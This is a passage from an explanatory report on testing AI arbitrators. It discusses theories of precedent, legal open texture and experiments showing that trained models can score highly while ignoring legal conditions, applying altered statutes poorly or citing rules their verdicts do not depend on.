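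In the reason model, the builder's win depends on how someone describes the facts. If the owner's ignorance of the cost counts as a factor for the owner, and not merely as the absence of a factor for the builder, the arbitrator can rely on it to distinguish the restaurant case. Mullins doubts that any one policy on missing factors works everywhere. In a trade secrets case, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. The record may also have gaps, and a lack of evidence about what the owner knew doesn't establish that the owner was ignorant of the cost.

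Later courts can also reread a precedent more narrowly. Mullins gives the example of an old English doctrine under which employers weren't liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. An arbitrator could similarly reread the restaurant case as depending on both acceptance and knowledge, so the bakery's owner could still win.

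Mullins proves that if courts may always reread precedents this way, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, because the two conditions above are identical once R includes all of the winner's factors. Horty rejects such rereading as implied overruling, while Grant Lamond, whose earlier work Horty drew on, counts it as a common way of distinguishing precedents. Mullins treats it as a constrained form of overruling and argues that practical limits on it can keep the two models distinct.

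So specialists disagree about whether the restaurant precedent settles the bakery dispute, and anyone who writes a test has to take a side. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on distinguishing precedents, counts it as a distinction when the earlier winner had a strength that is missing from the new case. By that definition, a lawyer could use the bakery owner's ignorance of the cost to distinguish the precedent, but in the reason model that ignorance makes no difference to the outcome.

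Both models also leave out the rank of courts and, in their basic form, matters of degree, so notice given one day late counts the same as notice given six months late. They start from a list of factors that someone has already prepared. If the bakery's owner uses the storeroom while protesting about the bill, someone has to decide whether that is acceptance before either model can be applied.

### Open texture

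Written rules have the same difficulty. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it's unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear instances the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later used the term "open texture" to describe how legal terms have doubtful cases like these, even if they usually work smoothly.

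Better drafting can reduce open texture but not remove it. The chapter on formalism says this is because drafters can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in situations they didn't foresee. For example, people who ban vehicles to preserve peace and quiet have not decided whether quiet matters more than letting a child drive an electric toy car.

The word "signed" in the bakery's contract has open texture. An ink signature on a paper change order is a core case. A typed name under a text message is less clear, and so is a thumbs-up in reply to a quoted price, at least until a statute or court ruling covers them.

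Hart warned against resolving such doubts by treating some features of the standard case as always necessary and sufficient. If a judge defines a vehicle as anything that runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, the rule covers the electric toy car and leaves out the bicycle, whatever the consequences for the park. A classifier trained on paper change orders could make the same mistake by treating ink as a requirement. Language models may also apply rules formalistically, and comparing their decisions with those of human judges can help reveal this.

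The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but that doesn't settle whether the rule should keep out a war memorial. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, yet the law seems to be aimed at the other man. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language determines the core, and presumably had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra.

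The same can happen with change orders. One owner signs a stack of blank forms on the first day, and the builder fills in the work and the price before starting each extra. Another owner agrees on the work and the price by email but signs nothing. If the clause requiring signatures exists so that owners know what they will pay, the unsigned emails serve that purpose better than the signed forms.

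Hart partly answers this by noting that for some matters, such as the formalities for transferring land, what counts is a uniform procedure that everyone can easily identify. Parties may want a signature requirement for that reason, since it spares them an argument about what someone meant in an email. The UK Supreme Court's strict approach in *Rock Advertising* is closer to this view than to Fuller's. A tester therefore can't assume that the reading that looks more sensible in an individual case is correct.

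### Whether hard cases have right answers

Hart thought that applying a rule in its penumbra requires a choice. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because some resemblances to the clear cases are easier to defend than others, but the rule doesn't dictate it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts" in a community divided over whether signing a contract on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Lawyers talk as though such a contract must be either valid or invalid, and Dworkin argues that they may well be right, even if nobody can prove which it is.

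Dworkin compares law to a game in which people debate questions about David Copperfield that Dickens left open. Some answers explain David's behaviour better than others, so the players can have good reasons for an answer they can't prove. In law, Dworkin argues, the right answer is the one that the best justification of the settled law supports. He judges a justification by how well it fits that law and how sound it is as political morality.

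The game also has questions with no answer, such as what David's blood type is, because nothing in the novel bears on them. Dworkin thought such legal questions must be extremely rare in Britain and the United States, if they exist at all, because those systems have so much settled law. He accepted that two justifications may well fit the law equally in a system with few settled rules. Searching the law reports is unlikely to resolve his disagreement with Hart, because majority and dissenting opinions both argue that one side has the better case, and whenever one scholar claims to have found a tie, another will dispute it.

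On Hart's view, a tester should either leave penumbral disputes out of the accuracy score or accept either outcome and assess the AI's reasons. Fuller's view makes the test harder to build, because the tester can't identify the easy disputes by their wording alone and has to give the AI enough context to work out the clause's purpose.

If Dworkin is right, there probably is a correct answer to whether the London builder can go back on the signed letter accepting £12,000. An AI arbitrator that gets it wrong denies one of the parties what they are entitled to, but the tester can't prove which answer is wrong. A panel of lawyers could vote on it, but that would measure professional opinion without establishing the correct answer. So both Hart and Dworkin give a tester reason to distrust a score based on one recorded outcome per hard case. If two AI arbitrators decided the letter in opposite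 ways for equally careful reasons, Hart could accept both awards, whereas Dworkin would normally have to call one of them a mistake.

### Why a collection of awards may contain no single rule

Hart, Fuller and Dworkin wrote about public legal systems, in which courts publish their decisions and generally follow earlier ones. In arbitration, an earlier award on the same clause generally doesn't bind a later tribunal, although an arbitrator who applies New Hampshire law should still follow the New Hampshire Supreme Court. Most awards are also unpublished, so arbitrators often couldn't follow each other even if they wanted to. Some awards, particularly in the United States, give no reasons, so the reason model can't be used on them. By contrast, tribunals in sports and investor-state disputes publish many awards and often follow earlier ones without being strictly obliged to.

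*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses a small set of trade secret cases to show what happens when decisions conflict. The plaintiff wins one case, but the defendant wins another in which the plaintiff's position is stronger. Under the result model, a third case should then go to the plaintiff because of the first decision and to the defendant because of the second.

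Something similar could easily happen with change orders. Suppose one arbitrator finds for a builder who had no signed order and gave late notice, because the owner accepted the work. Another finds for an owner who accepted the work and knew about the extra cost, because nobody had signed an order. In the bakery dispute, again leaving out the window, the accepted work favors the builder and the missing signature favors the owner. The dispute is at least as strong for each side as the one that side won.

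In a court system, an appeal would probably resolve this conflict, but two confidential awards can contradict each other indefinitely. A classifier trained on many such pairs might learn that builders win about half of these disputes. That could be an accurate forecast, but it isn't a rule an arbitrator could apply. If the clear disputes are mostly the ones that settle, the awards may look even less consistent.

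Parties can also authorise an arbitrator to decide by fairness instead of by law, which lawyers call deciding *ex aequo et bono*. In the storeroom dispute, one such arbitrator might award $9,000 because the builder did useful work but should have mentioned the price, while another might award the cost of the materials and labour. Hart similarly says that standards such as a "fair rate" are clear in extreme cases, but that between the extremes a decision-maker looks for a reasonable compromise, and there may be no single correct one. If the training data include awards based on fairness and awards based on law without labels to distinguish them, a model could learn to split bills even when the parties have asked for a decision under New Hampshire law.

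An arbitrator's award can be final and still be wrong. Hart compares a supreme court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling counts even when it is mistaken, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". An arbitrator who has to apply New Hampshire law is like the ordinary scorer, so statutes and court precedents are a better guide to the correct answer than past awards. An arbitrator told to decide by fairness is closer to scorer's discretion, but an award of $180,000 for an $18,000 storeroom would still be wrong.

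### Which new disputes have a checkable answer

When a new dispute has new facts of a familiar type, its answer can usually be checked. The dispute over the skylight ordered by voicemail has the same factors as the storeroom dispute, so the earlier outcome applies under both models of precedent. A tester can write the answer key in advance, as long as it is based on the governing law rather than on a single award.

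When a dispute combines familiar factors in a new way, a tester can check the AI's outcome only some of the time. If both models force the same result, the tester has a fairly secure answer. If only the reason model forces a result, the answer depends on a disputed theory. If neither model does, the tester can check only whether the AI's reasons contradict an existing precedent. An example is the case of the owner who paid for the window but insisted in the same email on signed orders from then on.

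For a new industry, contract form or legal system, the answer key has to come from the rules that now apply. Those rules will make some answers clear even if no award in the training data reflects them. In London, the test for estoppel is settled, but it is much less clear whether paying for one window meets it.

A change in the law works the same way, except that some outcomes in the old data become wrong. Under the California act, a tester can immediately check whether an AI arbitrator applied the 30-day deadline and calculated the monthly interest correctly, but may have to wait for the courts to decide the effect of a missing signature.

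When no rule or past decision settles a question, a tester cannot check whether the AI arbitrator reached the correct outcome. On Hart's view there may be no single correct outcome, and even if Dworkin is right that there is one, nobody can demonstrate it. The tester can still check whether the arbitrator describes the conflicting authorities accurately and recognises that the question is open, which could be grounds for referral to a human.

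Researchers can sometimes create legal questions with checkable answers. Arbel and Hoffman did so in *Generative Gap Filling*, responding to the objection that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth against which to test an AI. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the missing term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and practising lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

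This is good evidence that the rest of a contract can reveal a lot about what the parties agreed on a missing point. But the parties in the experiment had thought about the hidden terms and agreed on them, whereas parties to a contract with a real gap may have overlooked the issue or failed to agree. The method also tests predictions about a bargain rather than the law, so it could help with a contract that lacks a change order clause, but not with whether English law should hold the London builder to the £12,000 letter.

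## Experiments with invented cases whose right answers are known

Researchers who invent cases write the rule first and then generate the facts, so they know the right answer to every case and why it is right. The reason is often unclear from real awards. Knowing both lets researchers measure separately how often a system reaches the correct outcome and whether it relies on the correct rationale. Invented cases are also useful for testing language models, because no model can have been trained on them until someone publishes them.

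Invented cases are much simpler than real disputes, because nobody lies, every relevant fact is stated, and the rule usually leaves no room for interpretation. Doing well on them is therefore only weak evidence that a system would handle an arbitration well. Failure is more worrying, since a system that misses a condition in a simple problem will probably also miss it when the facts are spread across 400 pages of emails.

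### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Claimants qualify only if they meet all six of these conditions:

- They are at least 60 (women) or 65 (men).
- They paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the UK.
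- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or more than 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to the twelve that decide whether someone qualifies, so each case had 64 inputs. Half of the 2,400 training cases qualified. The other 1,200 formed six groups of 200, one for each condition for qualifying. Every case in a group failed that group's condition, and the remaining facts were random, so most cases failed other conditions too.

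Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on these cases. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units. The three networks had one, two and three hidden layers (those between input and output). On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

Bench-Capon then examined what the networks had learned by varying the age of claimants who met every other condition from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers would have awarded the benefit to a five-year-old. Age and sex had some effect on the decisions of the third network, which had the lowest score of the three, but its age thresholds were far too low and were 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. Distance to the hospital had no effect on any network's decisions.

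### How four conditions can score 99%

A network can ignore two of the six conditions and still score almost 99%, because most claimants who fail one condition also fail another. A network that applies four conditions perfectly and ignores the other two will correctly accept all 1,200 qualifying claims and reject the 800 claims from the four groups whose conditions it applies.

That leaves the 400 claims from the age and distance groups. Bench-Capon assumed that a claim with random facts fails any given condition half the time. The first known condition then catches 200 of the 400, the second catches 100 of those left, the third 50 and the fourth 25. The remaining 25 bad claims get through, so the network is right on 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or about 98.95%.

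A network that has learned k conditions accepts (1,200 − 200k) / 2^k bad claims. A network that has learned only two accepts 200 bad claims and scores about 92%.

Bench-Capon also wrote a harder test, in which each failing claim failed on exactly one condition. The networks could no longer reject a claim by detecting some other condition it happened to fail, and their scores dropped to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would still have scored 83.3%, since it would accept all the qualifying claims and reject two-thirds of the others. So the networks had learned even those four conditions imperfectly.

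Retraining on claims that failed only one condition helped a lot. The network with one hidden layer now scored 97.91% on the harder test, and the one with two scored 98.08%. The third never learned the task properly. The retrained network still accepted people who were too young, women from about 45 and men from about 50, but it got the five-year difference between them right. It also took distance into account, though it put the change at about 40 miles instead of 50. Its score on the ordinary test was 99.25%, the same as before retraining, so that score did not reflect the improvement.

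It is unclear whether real claims would look more like the first training set or the second. Bench-Capon thought that people tend to claim only if they have some chance of qualifying, so most real failed claims might fail on only one or two conditions. The same could be true of arbitration if hopeless claims settle, and awards would then be better training data than a random sample of disputes. But this depends on claimants understanding the conditions, and Bench-Capon was wary of relying on the argument where nobody already knows the rule.

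Bench-Capon also tried to recover the rule from a trained network by reversing the problem, with the outcome as the input and the facts as the output. Most of the relevant facts stood out, but two irrelevant facts ranked above the claimant's sex. Distance and type of patient did not appear in the top twelve, because each matters only in combination with the other. Bench-Capon concluded that a network might help to check a hypothesis about the rule but was less useful for forming one.

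### A replication and a real statute

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, running each version 50 times. They also tested the two neglected conditions separately. In each of these tests, every claimant met the other five conditions, so the claim depended only on age and sex, or only on distance and type of patient. The table gives results for networks with one hidden layer.

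| Study and training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.25% | 72.25% | – | – |
| 1993, 2,400 single-failure cases | 99.25% | 97.91% | – | – |
| 2021, 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2021, 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2021, 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

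The original finding held up. With 2,400 ordinary cases, the networks did little better than chance on the two neglected conditions. Twenty times as much data helped only a little, even though the score on ordinary cases rose to 99.8%.

A network that knew four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two, age and distance, would score about 99.8%. In the replication's data, a random claimant fails the contributions condition about 81% of the time and the capital condition about 70%, more than the half that Bench-Capon assumed for each condition. So of 400 claims that should fail on age or distance, only about six would meet the other four conditions.

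The replication also shows that an institution choosing between two systems by ordinary accuracy could choose the one that does worse on the harder test. When Steging and colleagues trained on 2,400 single-failure cases, the ordinary score fell to about 96%, but the score on the harder test rose from 72% to about 91%.

The networks could learn the neglected conditions. In a simplified version with only those two conditions and no irrelevant facts, they scored about 98% or more on both, whichever kind of training data they got. They seem to have neglected these conditions in the full version because learning them would have done little to improve their scores on the ordinary training data.

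Steging and colleagues then used real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair the damage from a wrongful act. They reduced these to five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, with some exceptions. The ten facts allow 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112. Networks trained on all the cases were perfect or nearly perfect. A more realistic set of 500 cases covered about 35% of the possibilities, and networks trained on it still scored 98–99% on the ordinary test.

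One of the conditions is imputability, meaning that the act can be attributed to the person who did it. To test whether the networks had learned this condition, Steging and colleagues used 128 cases that met all the others. In 16 of these the act was not imputable, so there was no duty to repair. The researchers report that the networks predicted a duty in 87.5% of such cases, but the networks' accuracy of 91–94% on this test implies a lower figure, between half and three-quarters. On either figure, the networks largely failed to apply the condition.

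This was easy to miss. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone, so the 250 no-duty cases in the training set would include about four of them. A network that ignored imputability would lose less than one percentage point on the ordinary test.

Change order awards could easily have the same gap. Suppose a state's law bars claims by builders who give notice too late, but nearly every builder who gave late notice also lacked a signed order and never mentioned a price. A classifier that gave no weight to notice could still be almost as accurate on held-out awards. But it would get the bakery dispute wrong if the builder had done everything right except send the notice on time.

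### Testing the rationale directly

Steging and colleagues turned their experiments into a three-step method, which they compare to the way programmers test each component of a program separately. The tester first measures the system's ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. Experts then write test cases for particular parts of the rationale. Finally, the tester runs the system on those cases and compares its answers with what the rule requires. If the system fails, developers can change the training data to cover the missing condition.

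The method works on any system that produces answers, because it doesn't require looking inside the system. An arbitration institution could write fifty disputes in which the builder's only problem is late notice, along with fifty copies in which the notice is on time. Such pairs would also help detect underspecification.

The main drawback is that the tester must already know the rationale. A lawyer can find the rationale for the change order rule in statutes and published judgments, but it is much harder to find one for the unwritten habits of arbitrators whose awards give no reasons. The method also does not specify how to construct the test cases, so a tester may never think to check the condition the system has missed.

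Tools that explain a model's decisions don't remove the need for such tests. In a follow-up, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input affects a model's output. The tools could show which facts mattered to the networks. But a network could be highly accurate and pick out the relevant facts yet still have an unsound rationale, and the tools did not fully expose this. A tool could presumably show that age matters without making it obvious that the threshold is 45.

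All of these networks were small and received facts as neat lists of numbers. Language models are trained on a great deal of legal text and can be given the rule in words, so they might avoid such mistakes. But experiments on them have tested somewhat different skills, including comparing precedents and following statutes that differ from the real ones.

### Finding the distinctions that matter

Zhang and colleagues used invented trade secret cases to study how language models distinguish precedents. A program draws four factors for the new case and four for the precedent from the standard list of 26 in CATO, a 1990s system for teaching legal argument. Another program then works out the correct analysis from formal definitions.

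A distinction can be a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case. It is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the other side can't downplay it. Emphasising and downplaying both depend on a diagram that links each factor to broader legal concerns.

In the bakery dispute, for example, the bakery owner's lawyer would point out that the restaurant's owner knew the extra work would cost more. The broader concern might be whether the owner agreed to pay. If nothing else in the bakery case suggests that the owner agreed, the lawyer can emphasise the difference. But if the earlier payment for the window also suggests it, the builder's lawyer can downplay the difference, so it isn't significant. Under the full definition, weak support for a concern doesn't count if a factor on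 the other side bears strongly on the same concern.

Zhang and colleagues set three tasks with 253 instances each. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the "thinking" version of Qwen3. They also tested a version of Qwen3 that answers directly.

On the first task, all the models listed the distinctions perfectly. On the second, they had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a given distinction and whether the other side could downplay it. The reasoning models scored between 64.82% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.09% (GPT-5). On the third task, finding all the significant distinctions in a pair of cases, they scored between 11.46% and 33.99%. The version of Qwen3 without reasoning got 30.04% on the second task and nothing right on the third.

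The scores on the third task understate the models' ability, because an answer counted only if it matched the correct set exactly. One example that Zhang and colleagues discuss has four distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 79% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 38% of the time. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 79% on the second task and 34% on the third, so the strict scoring could account for most of its drop. It can't account for GPT-5's drop, because at 92% per distinction GPT-5 should have scored about 72%, and no model scored above 34%. GPT-5 apparently had trouble doing all the steps together.

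These models date from 2025, and no retest on the much stronger models of 2026 seems to have been published, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The task was also unusual, because the models got lists of factors and formal definitions instead of stories, and had to analyse an argument without deciding who should win. An arbitrator who missed one of several significant distinctions might still reach the right outcome.

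On the second task, GPT-5 wrote about 45% more reasoning for its wrong answers than for its right ones, so the length of its reasoning may help in deciding which disputes to refer to a human. Long reasoning could just mean that a question is hard, but that is also a reason to refer it. An institution would have to check whether the pattern holds for full disputes and newer models.

### Combining many precedents

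Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, asked models for the outcomes of invented credit card applications. Five factors, such as a stable job, favoured approval, and five, such as missed payments, favoured rejection. Each of the 50 test sets had ten past applications with known outcomes and five new ones, with between six and ten factors.

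A formal method determined the correct answer. It starts with a default outcome, such as rejection. A past case is relevant only if the new application has all of its factors, and a relevant case can override a less detailed one with the opposite outcome. Suppose the bank once rejected someone with a limited credit history, and once approved someone with a limited history and a low income but a stable job. The method rejects a new applicant who has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank, because the approved case has factors that this applicant lacks.

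When GPT-4o got all the cases and instructions for the method in one prompt, it did worse as the number of factors increased. With six factors, it was right 64% of the time if the default was rejection and 54% if it was approval. With ten, those figures fell to 28% and 44%. Models sometimes just counted the factors for and against, even though they were instructed not to consider which side a factor favoured.

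Fungwacharakorn and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which the language model only read the past cases and picked out their factors, and a program did the rest. With ten factors, the hybrid was right 98% and 96% of the time using GPT-4o. These results are weaker evidence for dividing the work than they seem, because an application with all ten factors makes every past case relevant, so the model can't go wrong by including irrelevant ones. With six factors, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant. The model included too many others, and the hybrid was right just 24% and 46% of the time.

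The past outcomes were also random unless all of an applicant's factors pointed the same way, so they reflected no sensible lending policy, and a model that tried to infer one would score lower. Both models in the experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are now old. A hybrid arbitrator probably still depends on accurate reading of the precedents. If the language model wrongly treats *RJH Builders* as relevant, the logic program will still apply it to the dispute.

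### Recognising a concept or its usual wording

It is easier to establish whether language models pick up legal factors at all. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for the 26 CATO factors inside three small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Language models wrote short passages for each factor, varying the industry and style, and other models checked the labels. In a blind audit, human judgement matched the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

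Zhang and Ashley then trained a simple classifier to tell passages with a given factor from passages without it, using each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For every factor in every model, the best AUC was at least 0.998.

However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of words also had a near-perfect AUC. A passage about a company without security measures tends to use words like "unrestricted" or "no access controls", so the experiment can't separate the legal concept from its usual wording. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest using passages that change the legal facts but keep the words, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

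Some of their results hint at why that would be worth doing. They also looked for individual internal features that predict each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single predictor of both whether someone *could* reverse-engineer a product and whether the defendant *had* done so. These factors are related, but they can affect a case differently. In the bakery case, a similar pair would be whether the owner could have worked out that the storeroom cost extra and whether the owner actually knew. A model could still separate the two factors by combining several features.

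The experiment also does not show whether the models use this information when they make decisions. One way to find out would be to suppress a feature and check whether the answer changes, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work.

### Statutes that differ from the real ones

A language model may answer a question about a real statute from memory, so some researchers change the statute or invent a new one. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on invented statutes that define one nonsense word in terms of another. GPT-3 struggled even with these very simple rules. Modern models are far better, and the 2026 test with the legal system of a fictional country was much harder than this one.

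*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) started from SARA, a public set of tax questions with statute text and invented taxpayers. To check whether models had seen the questions before, the researchers first asked each model to pick out the original wording from close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored over 90% on this test and the older GPT-4o under 30%. High scores on the original tax questions could therefore partly reflect memory.

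They then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the taxpayers' circumstances or in both. On questions that required some calculation to decide whether a statement followed from the statute, GPT-5 scored 98% on the originals, 85% when either the statute or the taxpayers' circumstances changed, and 73% when both did. They also had GPT-5 translate each taxpayer's story into Prolog, a logic programming language, so that a program could apply the rules. With this method it scored 95% on all four versions.

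Memory may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. GPT-4.1, an older model, went from 80% on the originals to 84% on the version with both changes, where it beat GPT-5. Yet when the question was how much tax someone owed, GPT-5 gave the exact amount in 74% of the cases with both changes and GPT-4.1 in only 32%, so GPT-5 was clearly better at applying the new rules. The false statements in many of the altered questions gave amounts only 1–5% away from the correct one, so part of the drop may come from accepting amounts that are almost right. GPT-5's score fell much less when it had to give the exact amount, from 80% to 74%.

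The Prolog experiment tested the translation of facts but not of statutes, because people had written the rules in Prolog by hand. On questions that needed no calculation, GPT-5 scored 90% when it read the statute directly and 81% when it used Prolog. For an AI arbitrator in California, this suggests using a program to count the 30 days and calculate the interest. It is less clear that a program would help to decide whether an owner's conduct amounts to waiver.

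*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced the names and citations in real cases with fictitious ones, and the models' performance barely changed. This makes it unlikely that they did well just by recognising famous case names, although they could still have remembered the substance of the cases.

Legislatures can also make bigger changes to a law than altering its numbers. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five systems for predicting judgments handled 31 types of revision, such as adding a condition or narrowing the group of people an article covers. It specified how the revision should affect the prediction instead of giving an answer for every case. For instance, if an amendment removes a group from an article's scope, the outcome for someone in that group should change. This technique, called metamorphic testing, could be useful in arbitration, because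 a tester can often say that a new fact should weaken a claim without knowing who should win.

The systems were reliable when a revision should leave the outcome unchanged, but did much worse when it should change the outcome. Language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision concerned the length of a sentence. All the systems did better when a revision was explicit than when the wording only implied it. Han and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that the systems were matching keywords.

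A test in which most edits don't affect the outcome would hide this weakness, since a system could pass by never changing its answer. A test with the opposite imbalance would reward a system that changes its answer at every edit. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) therefore includes both edits that should change a prediction and edits that shouldn't.

Models also struggle with exceptions when they are given all the rules. *RuleWeaver* (2026) gave 11 models 200 complex rules and scenarios that called for five of them. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score when the rules came from one source, about 54 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with about 50 when they came from several. The models were especially weak on questions where an exception decided whether a rule applied. Newer models may well do better, but the builder's case depends on an exception in both New Hampshire (waiver) and London (estoppel).

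In all of these tests, the right answer follows from the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, so the rule alone doesn't settle the answer. In one vignette, the owner of a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. One visitor enters in brand new shoes, and another enters barefoot with filthy feet. The models' judgements closely match those of human participants. This is encouraging for disputes like the one about signed blank forms and unsigned emails, but it shows agreement with people's ordinary sense of rules, and a court that applies *Rock Advertising* may still insist on the wording.

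### Whether the cited rule produced the answer

Unlike the networks of 1993, a language model can cite a rule for its verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether the verdicts of seven open models depend on the rules they cite. It kept the facts of each case the same and replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one. When the models had to justify their verdicts, they named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts depended on it much less. Swapping the authority changed the verdict at most 21.7% of the time on one set of questions about US precedents, and between 30% and 76.7% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

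A verdict that stays the same isn't always a mistake. An unrelated statute may support neither outcome, and a model forced to choose could reasonably stick with what the facts suggest. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a correct citation in a draft award as proof that the cited rule determined the outcome. A reviewer could rerun the dispute under a governing law that clearly requires a different result and see whether the award changes.

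Wrong answers can be just as hard to interpret. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, studied questions about the differing state income limits for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Some wrong answers matched another state's limit, which could mean the model had used the wrong state's figure. But when Feng added more of the correct state's own records to the comparison, the number of wrong answers that matched only other states fell by 68–78%. More than half of the errors the models made consistently then matched two or more documented sources, so the answer alone couldn't show which source the model had used.

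Awards of money have the same problem. Suppose a bakery in California owes $18,000, and an AI arbitrator adds $1,080 in interest. That amount equals three months' interest at the California act's rate of 2% a month, or six months' interest at a contract rate of 1% a month. To find out which rate the system applied, a tester would have to fix the number of months and choose a contract rate other than 2%.

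## Tests on real court decisions from later years and other countries

Real court decisions give researchers untidy facts, real judges and laws that changed over the years, but not the known rules of invented cases. The decisions also have dates, so researchers can train a model on one period and test it on the next, which is close to what an AI arbitrator would face in use.

In the usual experiment, called outcome prediction, a model reads the facts of a case and picks one of a few outcomes. Its score depends a lot on how the researchers choose the test cases. Many pick them at random from all the decisions and train the model on the rest. If an institution did this with its change order awards from 2015 to 2026, a test award from 2024 would have similar awards in the training data, such as others from 2024 that followed the same recent court ruling. But a system that starts work in January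 2027 has no 2027 awards to learn from. Training on the earlier awards and testing on the later ones imitates that situation. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, list many studies of legal texts that split their data at random and warn that this makes estimates of performance too optimistic.

Most of the studies below report macro-F1 as well as accuracy or instead of it. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model found. The two combine into

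F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Suppose builders win 80 of 100 disputes and a model always answers "builder wins". Its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for builders' wins and 0 for owners' wins, so its macro-F1 is 0.44, or 44 on the 100-point scale most of these papers use.

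### Early results and leaked outcomes

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reviews early attempts to predict court rulings. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, but they used only 584 cases, and critics got lower scores with similar methods on larger collections. In 2017, Katz and colleagues predicted about 28,000 US Supreme Court outcomes with 70% accuracy. This is only slightly better than always predicting a win for the party that asked for review, which is right nearly 68% of the time because the court tends to take cases that it has some reason to reverse. In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted the European court's rulings with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone.

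The most impressive early score was 98.6%, on decisions of France's Cour de cassation. Zambrano thinks it is too good to be true. The court introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it will reject the appeal and a slightly different one when it will allow it, so a model could predict the outcome from the phrase without learning any law.

This is an extreme case of Medvedeva and McBride's objection that judges write up the facts after deciding and so leak the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure the leak in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. They gave their models a few words describing each claim and a short summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries with a prompt designed to exclude the outcome, but human readers still found hints of it in 26% of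 the test claims.

Watson and colleagues then had a language model review the 5,000 three-word phrases that a simple classifier used. It picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier that used only these 200 phrases had a macro-F1 of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the full classifier and about 51 for law PhD students who read the same summaries. When the researchers retrained the full classifier without the 200 phrases, it scored 61.6, nearly as high as before.

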